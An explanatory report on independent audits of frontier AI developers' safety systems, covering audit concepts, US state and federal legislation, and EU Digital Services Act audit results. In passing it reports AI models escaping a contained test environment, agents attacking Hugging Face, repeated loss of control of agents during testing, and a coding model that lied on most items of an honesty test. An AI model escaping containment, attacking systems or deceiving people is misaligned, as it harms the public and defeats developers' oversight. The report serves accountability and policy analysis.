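# Independent audits of AI companies' safety systems: what they cover, what powers they need and what they publish

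## What a third-party audit is and why company reports need checking

In a third-party audit, an independent body checks an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria and puts its conclusion in writing. Accountants check company accounts this way every year. Few such checks exist for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. These companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks a company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk, and system cards, which report the test results for each new model. But each company writes its own framework, runs or commissions the tests and decides what goes into the card. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that companies "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).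 In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits but does not plan to perform them.

Publishing more information would only partly help. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that much of the important detail is legitimately confidential and that the rest often takes an expert to interpret. A full public account of how a company guards its models against theft, for example, would help thieves. Public material also rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The paper proposes an approach used in other industries, in which an outsider reads the private records and publishes a conclusion that others can use. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test or insure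 AI systems and might gain from a market in audits, but this does not weaken the point about confidential detail.

### The parts of an audit

An audit needs a claim, criteria, evidence, a conclusion and a reader who relies on it. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy document published in May 2026, says that before deployment the company's models go through evaluations designed to show whether they may have reached a new tier of risk. The claim to audit would be that OpenAI did this for a particular model. The criteria would be the framework's own tiers and testing rules, perhaps together with a law or an industry standard. The evidence would be dated test logs, proof that the tested version was the released version, records of the decision to release, and interviews with the staff involved. The conclusion would state whether the evidence supports the claim. The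 reader would be someone who acts on that conclusion without seeing the evidence. Kahn's examples are businesses buying AI models, insurers writing policies for them, and investors.

An audit can be of little use if its criteria are weak. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's analysis for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes two Anthropic documents, a detailed voluntary policy and a thinner compliance framework for California law. The framework has risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. That motive is Gallagher's inference, but a company can fully meet a weak commitment whatever its reason for writing it. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors both verify the company's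 claims and judge its practices against outside standards.

Several other activities resemble an audit, and companies and journalists sometimes use the words loosely.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Results like these can serve as evidence in an audit, but they don't show whether the company tested everything it had promised to test or acted on what it found.

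In *red-teaming*, testers act as attackers and try to make a safeguard fail. A successful attack shows that the safeguard has a weakness, but an unsuccessful one means little unless the reader knows how long the testers tried and what access they had.

*Certification* is a formal statement that an organisation or product meets a fixed standard, and it usually follows an audit. OpenAI lists certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which accountants test whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. The company therefore already accepts outside audits of how it protects data, but its framework is much looser on dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts, including third-party evaluators.

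In a *regulator's inspection or investigation*, a public authority uses its legal power to choose a target and demand documents. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), for example, announced in September that California's Attorney General had subpoenaed documents from OpenAI. An auditor, by contrast, usually works under a contract with the company, even where a law requires the company to hire one.

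### Who does the checking, and how sure they are

Auditors classify reviews by the reviewer's relation to the company. In a first-party review, the company examines itself. For example, OpenAI has promised to reassess its governance framework at least once a year. In a second-party review, someone with a direct interest, typically a customer, examines the company. A hospital might test a medical chatbot before signing the contract, for instance. In a third-party review, the reviewer is neither the company nor its customer.

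Calling an assessment a third-party audit does not guarantee much independence. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who currently give outsiders access to private information do so through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is published afterwards.

Readers also need to know how thoroughly the reviewer checked. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty, the auditor tests the company's controls, samples its records and states the conclusion in positive form: "In our opinion, the company ran, in all material respects, the tests that its framework requires." For *limited assurance*, the reviewer mostly questions staff and analyzes documents broadly, then states the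 conclusion in negative form: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company omitted a required test."

A reviewer can honestly write the negative sentence after looking in only a few places, though a hurried reader might think the two sentences mean the same thing. Large companies' annual accounts normally carry reasonable assurance, while a review of half-year figures often gives only limited assurance.

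In accounting, an error is material if it could change a reader's decision, and auditors usually set a threshold in money. AI safety has no settled equivalent. If a company skipped a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons, that would surely be material. It is less clear whether running the test two days late, or on a slightly earlier version of the model, would be. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

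### Two kinds of safety system

Frontier developers run two rather different kinds of safety system, and an auditor could examine either.

A typical safeguard against catastrophic harm is a test, before release, of whether a model helps people make weapons. OpenAI sorts chemical and biological capability into three tiers. A model reaches Tier 2 if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Tier 3 includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that possibility.

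A trust-and-safety system is the software, staff and rules a company uses to detect and respond to harmful use of its product by particular users. A typical control is a human review queue for violent chats. Software flags a conversation in which a user seems to be planning an attack, and an employee reads it and decides whether to do nothing, close the account or alert the police. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 showed how serious the decision about alerting the police can be. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police. The two systems overlap, because software and human reviewers also watch for people seeking help with weapons.

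Weapons tests and review queues leave different evidence. A company may run its full set of weapons tests only a few times a year, and each round should produce a long file that an auditor can read in full. A review queue produces a steady stream of small decisions, so the auditor has to sample them. The public also sees less of the queue. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, which reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counted in its favour, but such reports don't cover the cases in which the company took no action.

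### How far public documents go

Outsiders can assess a company's published safety commitments by reading them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. According to the paper, low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also measure only what the companies wrote down. A company could ignore a thorough framework or test much more carefully than a thin one requires.

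Sometimes outsiders can also compare a company's promise with its conduct. Gallagher gives the example of xAI, which set a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. Because both numbers were published, outsiders could see the mismatch, and the only remaining dispute is whether the rule covered that model.

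Other disputes depend on facts that only the company knows. In February 2026 Google released a much stronger version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on an older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done additional ones. A week after the release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this model. Outsiders can only guess whether that is right from release dates and benchmark scores.

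In the same month, a dispute arose over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model rated as a high cybersecurity risk under the company's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what the developer intends. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed it could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but two outside commentators thought it perfectly clear, according to Gallagher, who also notes that OpenAI had no robust way to evaluate the model's ability to work independently. Outsiders could dispute the wording, but OpenAI held most of the evidence about whether the model had this ability.

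### The complaint of September 2026

The Midas Project next complained about an omission by OpenAI. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) that companies choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

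OpenAI's rules for this purpose are in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Midas Project looked for the resulting risk tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and found none. It alleged at least three violations of the Act. It emphasised loss of control because the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did apply to these models, has no assessment for that category.

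OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It also pointed to the findings it publishes in system cards and frameworks.

The framework partly supports both sides. OpenAI writes that it reviews the tiers for every risk category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, which supports the Midas Project's position. But it promises to estimate risks by tier only "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and gives no tier table for harmful manipulation. It also says that details of its assessments will appear in system cards "or in other reporting", so a tier missing from a system card doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke a promise.

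OpenAI had at least some evidence on which to base the missing tier. One mark of Tier 2 for loss of control is the ability to reliably evade detection, and the OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on whether the model can evade monitoring. But readers aren't given the judgement that should follow from such tests. OpenAI may have assigned a tier without publishing it, or it may never have assigned one. These would be very different failings, and outsiders can't tell which occurred. An auditor could ask for the dated record of the decision and probably find out in an afternoon.

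System cards are also a poor guide to what happens before a model's release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a contained testing environment and reached the internet. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against the company in November, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control over such tests. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, only when Hugging Face told it, and that the company has since admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations at the start of a case, but if the figure is accurate, it became public only through a state investigation. The incident also supports the view of Brundage and colleagues that auditors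 should examine the whole company as well as its finished models, since an unreleased model can cause harm.

### Expert grades in the AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 is the broadest recent attempt to judge these companies from outside. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gathered public documents up to June 3, 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven experts read the evidence and graded each company in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

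The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". It credited Anthropic for committing to third-party audits. It urged Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to create a way to audit its framework. It also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because of its varied outside testing, though such testing is a form of evaluation rather than an audit.

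The grades are informed opinion. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of a B and a D. Companies also gain credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, which have little to do with whether safeguards work. One of the seven reviewers, Robert Trager, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two works are not fully independent support for audits. The more basic limit is that the reviewers had only public documents and the companies' own survey answers. They could credit Anthropic with a commitment to audits without knowing what an auditor would find.

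## What an annual audit of an AI developer covers

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework (compliance), whether its public statements are true (accuracy), and whether its safeguards are good enough (adequacy). A company can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing every new model for help with biological weapons and showing the results to the chief executive before release. A model scores alarmingly high on the test. The chief executive reads the results, and the company releases the model the next day with no extra safeguards. The company has complied with its framework, and it can accurately tell the public that it tests every model for biological risks. But its safeguards are inadequate, because it did nothing to reduce the risk that the test found.

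Compliance is the easiest to audit, because the criteria are already written down and the auditor mainly needs records. To check accuracy, the auditor takes the company's public statements, including those in interviews and blog posts, and traces each one back to the evidence. Adequacy is harder to audit because someone has to decide how much protection is enough. The auditor can't rely on the company's framework to decide this, because the framework's quality is part of what is being judged. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from a US digital rights group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. It also finds little agreement about the key risks. For now, an opinion on adequacy will rest largely on expert judgement.

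If auditors check only compliance, companies have a reason to promise less. An auditor can test a promise to fix a security flaw within 24 hours, but has almost nothing to test if the company promised only to act "promptly". If a company's framework has little detail and would already pass, as Gallagher suspects is true of Anthropic's, adding detail would only make the audit harder.

### The audit duty in Illinois

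Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describes the law's annual audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places the duty on "large frontier developers". These are developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law does not cover companies that only build products on other firms' models, however high their revenue.

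A developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a framework begins on the same date, so an auditor hired that month would have almost nothing to examine. The act does not set the period each audit must cover or a deadline for finishing it. The first report based on a full year of evidence may not appear until 2029.

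Under the Illinois act, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's whole section on frameworks, not only with its own framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. The section bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, so the audit largely covers the accuracy of those statements too, though the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

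The audit barely assesses whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. A developer has to describe how it sets its thresholds, but it chooses the level. It could set a threshold so high that no model would cross it for years, and an auditor could still find that the developer had complied. The audit comes closest to judging quality in a required assessment of the company's internal controls, which includes whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them enough power.

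The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also explain the auditor's methods and include the lead auditor's signature. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

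The act also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors mostly lack the kind of established standards that accountants have. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, names only one generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023 and which companies are free to ignore. California passed a law in 2026, SB 813, under which a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for AI auditors. Until such standards exist, auditors in Illinois will have to choose much of their own method.

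### How California and New York lost their audits

Both states' laws once included audits. An early analysis of California's *SB 53* by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a requirement, starting in 2030, for annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September 2025 legislators had removed the requirement. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". At the same time, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (2025), published by Transformer, which covers AI policy, argued that enforcement had become more "trust" than "verify" because it now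 depended largely on employees speaking up.

New York's reasons for dropping the annual audit from its RAISE Act are less clear. *Frontier Model Safety* records a talk that Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, gave less than two weeks before the legislature's deadline of June 12, 2025. Bores listed a third-party audit among the bill's four requirements for companies. The New York State Senate's version of June 3 required an annual audit, starting as soon as the law took effect. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *New York S 6953*, shows a new version on June 9 and passage by both chambers on June 12. The audit was gone by then, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* does not include one among the passed bill's four main requirements. The list of sections in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lacks the earlier version's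 protections for employees who report dangers.

In a later interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), Bores described several rounds of edits from developers, as well as amendments in May and June, but gave no specific reason for dropping the audits. Industry pressure is a plausible explanation, though the evidence for it is much weaker than in California.

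New York's abandoned audit would have been tougher than the one Illinois adopted in SB 315. The New York State Senate's June 3 version required developers to have "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The auditor also had to check compliance with this requirement, which would have meant judging whether the safeguards were adequate. Unlike SB 315, the Senate version also required developers to write their rules clearly enough for a third party to see whether they had followed them, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

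### The federal bill

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. It would separate reviews of compliance from reviews of adequacy, and a company's size would determine which reviews it faced.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Illinois and measures a developer's size over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that spends billions but has no revenue would be exempt from both reviews. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (2025) mentions a possible example, Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to train models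 on a large scale without earning revenue. New York's bill at that time would have covered such a company because it counted only spending on training.

The federal bill would require every large or very large developer to have an annual compliance audit, beginning within a year of enactment. Much of its wording matches the Illinois law, but it would give auditors a right of access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. The federal audit would be narrower in another respect, because the auditor would check only whether the company complied with its published framework. A false claim in an interview would fall outside the audit unless it also revealed a breach of the framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for frameworks, which offers some protection against empty ones.

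Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would continually assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models the company uses only internally.

If Congress passed the bill as introduced, the Illinois audit might never begin. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws the bill is meant to override. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the override could remain in force even if a court struck down the federal rules, which would leave the states unable to restore theirs. The Illinois General Assembly was more cautious, allowing developers to comply through a federal law instead only if that law requires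 audits at least as strict. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), OpenAI endorsed the framework that the three states share as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

### Testing the federal benchmark

The IVO would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The definition contains no formula, but a natural reading is to compare expected values. Let *B* be the expected benefit of the model, *L* the loss if a catastrophe happens and *p* the probability that it will. The model passes if

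*B* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / *L*.

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of that catastrophe is below 1%. Two assessors might reasonably read the same evidence and estimate the probability at 0.5% and 2%. The first would have to accept the safeguards, and the second would have to reject them.

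If the expected benefits rise to $100 billion, the tolerable probability rises to 10%. The definition puts no ceiling on risk, so a more useful model is allowed to be more dangerous. It also doesn't matter under this definition whether the company could cheaply reduce the risk further. In the original example, a model with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe passes even if a modest safeguard would cut that to 0.05%. A rule requiring every reasonably practicable reduction in risk would require that safeguard.

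The comparison is also lopsided, because all anticipated benefits seem to count but only catastrophic risks do. The bill limits these to incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so it leaves out frauds and single deaths, however many there are. The people who benefit may not be the people at risk, since a pandemic would kill many who had never used the model. The company will usually know more than anyone else about the expected benefits, and it has a strong incentive to overestimate them.

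The definition still has some merit. A ban on all catastrophic risk would probably rule out every frontier model, since nobody can prove that the risk is zero. A standard that ignored benefits would need another way to decide how much risk is too much. Regulations could also make the test more precise. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, and each IVO would have to submit its measures and methods for approval before it got a licence. Those rules could include a maximum tolerable risk. Without one, the benchmark is weakest for the most capable models, because their benefits are the easiest to overstate.

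### An audit year

Neither the Illinois law nor the federal bill sets an audit timetable, but one could be modeled on financial audits. A developer might release four models in a year and revise its framework in June.

The audit begins in January with *scoping*, when the auditor and the company agree on the period and models the audit will cover, and on which version of the framework applied at each date. The auditor checks the company's list of models against records of large training runs, because the list may omit a model used only by the company's own engineers.

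The auditor then prepares a *risk assessment*, which ranks where a serious breach is most likely and is separate from the company's assessment of its models. For example, a release deserves more of the auditor's time than a minor update does if the company brought it forward by two weeks to keep up with a competitor, or if the model scored just below the threshold for stronger safeguards.

*Fieldwork* takes up most of the year. For each promise selected, the auditor reads the records, interviews the people who did the work and, where possible, watches them do it. The auditor may also repeat some tests to see whether the results match. Doing part of this during a release helps, because staff still remember why they made each decision, and a year later the only record of the meeting that approved the release may be a calendar entry.

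In November the auditor writes *draft findings*. Each should give the rule, what happened, why it happened and why it matters. For example, the framework required a biological weapons test on the final version of each model. The company tested one model, trained it for nine more days and released it without repeating the test. Staff said another test would have delayed the launch. As a result, nobody knows whether the extra training made the model more dangerous.

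The *company's response* might take two weeks. The company may produce a record that the auditor missed, or argue that nine days of training could not have made a material difference. The auditor should correct mistakes, but not soften a finding because the company dislikes it. If the auditor keeps both the draft and the response, a regulator can later see what changed. In Illinois, the final report must explain any material deviation, so it should include the company's reasons.

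In the *final conclusion*, the auditor decides whether the company substantially complied despite the findings. Missing a single retest might be compatible with substantial compliance if the model is weak, but probably isn't if the model is close to a dangerous threshold. If the company has lost the records, the auditor can't treat their absence as proof of compliance and should state in the conclusion what they couldn't check. The next audit starts by checking whether the company fixed the problems.

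### Taking one claim apart

An auditor can rarely test a company's public statement as written. For example, a company that says of its review queue for violent chats that "trained staff review automated flags in context" is making at least five claims.

| Testable statement | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every flag | The number of flags in the software's log matches the number that reviewers opened | Flags that expired in the queue or that software closed by itself |
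| Reviewers finish their training before they decide real cases | Dated training records and test results for every reviewer, including contractors | Decisions by a reviewer who had not yet finished the training |
| Reviewers see the context | Access logs showing that they opened the surrounding conversation and the account's history | A review screen that shows only the flagged message |
| The reviewer's judgement affects the outcome | Cases in which reviewers overruled the software | Final decisions that the software made before any review |
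| All this holds throughout the year | Similar results at night, during busy weeks and in less common languages | A month-long backlog, or flags in a language that no reviewer reads |

If a company says that staff review the flags its software raises, the auditor first has to find out what the company means. "Staff" might include contractors, and "review" might mean that people look at every flag or only at a sample. If the software raises 1,000 flags a day and reviewers open 400, the company could defend the statement as literally true, but a reader who took it to mean all 1,000 would have been misled.

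Some evidence is also less conclusive than it looks. An access log can show that a reviewer opened a long conversation but not that the reviewer read it. If the reviewer decided the case eight seconds later, the auditor should ask for an explanation. A reviewer who agrees with nearly every flag may be careless, or the flagging software may be very accurate. To tell which, the auditor could ask experienced reviewers to judge some of the same cases without seeing the original decisions.

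Even if all five statements are true, the system may be inadequate. For example, well-trained reviewers who can see the whole conversation may be following a rule under which they alert the police far too rarely.

### What these laws leave out of trust and safety

Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act would normally require anyone to audit that claim. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The federal definition is much the same but adds help with cyber weapons.

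A user who tells a chatbot about plans for a shooting fits none of these categories, however many people the user intends to kill. The mandatory audits therefore don't cover decisions like the one OpenAI faced before the Tumbler Ridge attack. They also don't cover most of how companies handle suicide, stalking, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children, or whether a company has enough reviewers. The Illinois ban on misleading statements doesn't cover these matters either, because it applies only to statements about catastrophic risk and the framework for managing it.

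If a company's framework relies on its review queue to catch people seeking help with biological weapons, the auditor should examine that queue. The same staff and software may handle threats of ordinary violence, and the auditor might notice problems with both. But the auditor would not have to look at the violence cases or report on them.

Another Illinois bill would have partly filled the gap. Representative Daniel Didech introduced HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which covered frontier developers and large chatbot providers. The latter were companies with at least $25 million in annual revenue and a chatbot that minors are likely to use and that has at least a million monthly users. The chatbot providers would have had to publish plans for preventing their chatbots from causing a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress,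 including through self-harm. They would also have had to report deaths and injuries to the Attorney General within 15 days of discovering them.

But the bill's audit requirement applied only to large frontier developers. A companion-chatbot company that built its product on someone else's model would have published a plan that no auditor had to check. It is less clear whether the audit would have covered child safety at a company such as OpenAI, which both trains frontier models and runs a popular chatbot. The auditor would have assessed compliance with the company's "public safety plan", but everywhere else the bill uses the term "public safety and child protection plan". Legislators may have meant the same document, but a company could argue that the shorter name excluded child safety. Even if the audit did include child safety, the bill covered harm to a child using the chatbot but not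 an attack that a user was planning on someone else.

HB 4705 gave auditors better instructions than SB 315 did. Auditors would have had to identify any part of a company's plan that was too vague for them to tell whether the company had complied, so a company would have had less to gain from writing "promptly" instead of "within 24 hours". They would also have judged whether the company's redactions were reasonable and whether its statements might be false or misleading. The bill also required frontier developers to write plans that would prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk" if followed. But it did not tell auditors to check whether a plan met that standard, so an inadequate plan could still have passed if it was clear and the company had followed it.

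### Whether a year is too long

Frontier developers release models much more often than once a year. OpenAI alone published three system cards between June and September 2026. If an audit covered a calendar year and its report appeared the following March, readers would learn about a January mistake about 14 months later, when the company might already have withdrawn the model.

This objection to compliance audits is weaker than it first seems, because they mainly test how a company works, and the same people often follow the same procedures for one model after another. A company that skips a retest in June because of a deadline may well do the same in September, so even a late report can expose a bad habit. Records also remain available if someone has a duty to keep them, and staff who expect an auditor to ask for a test log have a reason to make one.

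The delay matters much more when auditors judge whether safeguards are adequate. Safeguards that were good enough for one model may fail when the next is better at biology or at evading controls. An opinion written in March about last year's models may be of little use by June, even if it was correct.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the IVO would assess the company on a continuing basis. It would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. After each report, the company would have 14 days to describe how it was correcting any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the company's plans were adequate. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have to send an additional report to the company and the Under Secretary within seven days of reaching that view. The Under Secretary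 could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

This is much faster than an annual audit, but it has weaknesses. The continuing review would cover only very large developers, although a smaller one could also train a dangerous model. A company may need months to repair a safeguard, so a 14-day deadline will often produce a list of intentions. The bill allows this, since it covers actions that the company "has taken or intends to take". Reporting twice a year instead of once also doesn't make the underlying tests more reliable, so assessors who can't measure a danger well will still produce uncertain answers.

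The IVO's assessment is also not a condition of release, so a company could launch a model before the IVO had examined it. The company must give the IVO information on request, but the bill's section on IVOs doesn't require the company to tell them that a new model is coming. An IVO could learn of a launch from the news, and its seven-day deadline would start only once it had enough information to change its earlier opinion. Requiring notice and early access before each major release would fix much of this without making every release wait for a full audit.

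## What audits of online platforms have shown

Nobody has yet audited a frontier developer under the Illinois law, but the largest online platforms have gone through compulsory annual audits since 2024 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms and search engines. These audits cover much of what the American AI laws leave out, including how a company handles reports of illegal content and when it alerts the police.

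The strictest rules apply to services that at least 45 million people, about a tenth of the EU's population, use every month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and enforces the rules against them (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). There are 28 of them, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. They include Facebook, TikTok, Booking.com and Pornhub. Every year each service must assess its "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and take reasonable measures against them. Other duties are more specific. For example, a platform must confirm that it has received a user's report of illegal content and tell the user what it decided.

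### How the audits work

Under Article 37 of the act, each service hires and pays an independent auditor to check its compliance at least once a year. The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance that accountants use. The company must give the auditor access to its documents, databases and algorithms, make staff available for interviews and help the auditor use its testing environments. It must also help the auditor get relevant data from contractors who moderate content, and it may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

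Before testing begins, the company gives the auditor its benchmarks, the targets it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor bases the audit criteria on these, estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion on each obligation, and uses that estimate to decide how much testing to do. Some tests cover controls, meaning the company's internal procedures. Others, called substantive tests, check results directly, for instance by reviewing a sample of past decisions.

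The auditor then reaches one of three conclusions on each obligation. "Positive" means the company complied. "Positive with comments" also means it complied, but the auditor suggests an improvement, perhaps to its record-keeping. "Negative" means it did not comply. The auditor also gives an overall opinion on the same scale.

If the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, according to Article 37, reprinted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The company replies in an "audit implementation report", according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. It has a month to reply and may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and sets out an alternative. It must publish the audit report within three months of the audit but may redact confidential information.

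### Results so far

Companies published the first DSA audit reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that most social media platforms had chosen one of the Big Four accounting firms. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting instead.

The fullest figures come from two KPMG reviews of the published reports, *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) and *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG performs some of these audits, so it has an interest in how they are perceived. Its percentages for individual obligations seem to leave out cases where the auditor reached no conclusion.

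| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

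Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the first round, probably because it includes the two reports that gave no overall opinion. Temu and the pornography site XNXX were due to join the second round but had published nothing by December 2025.

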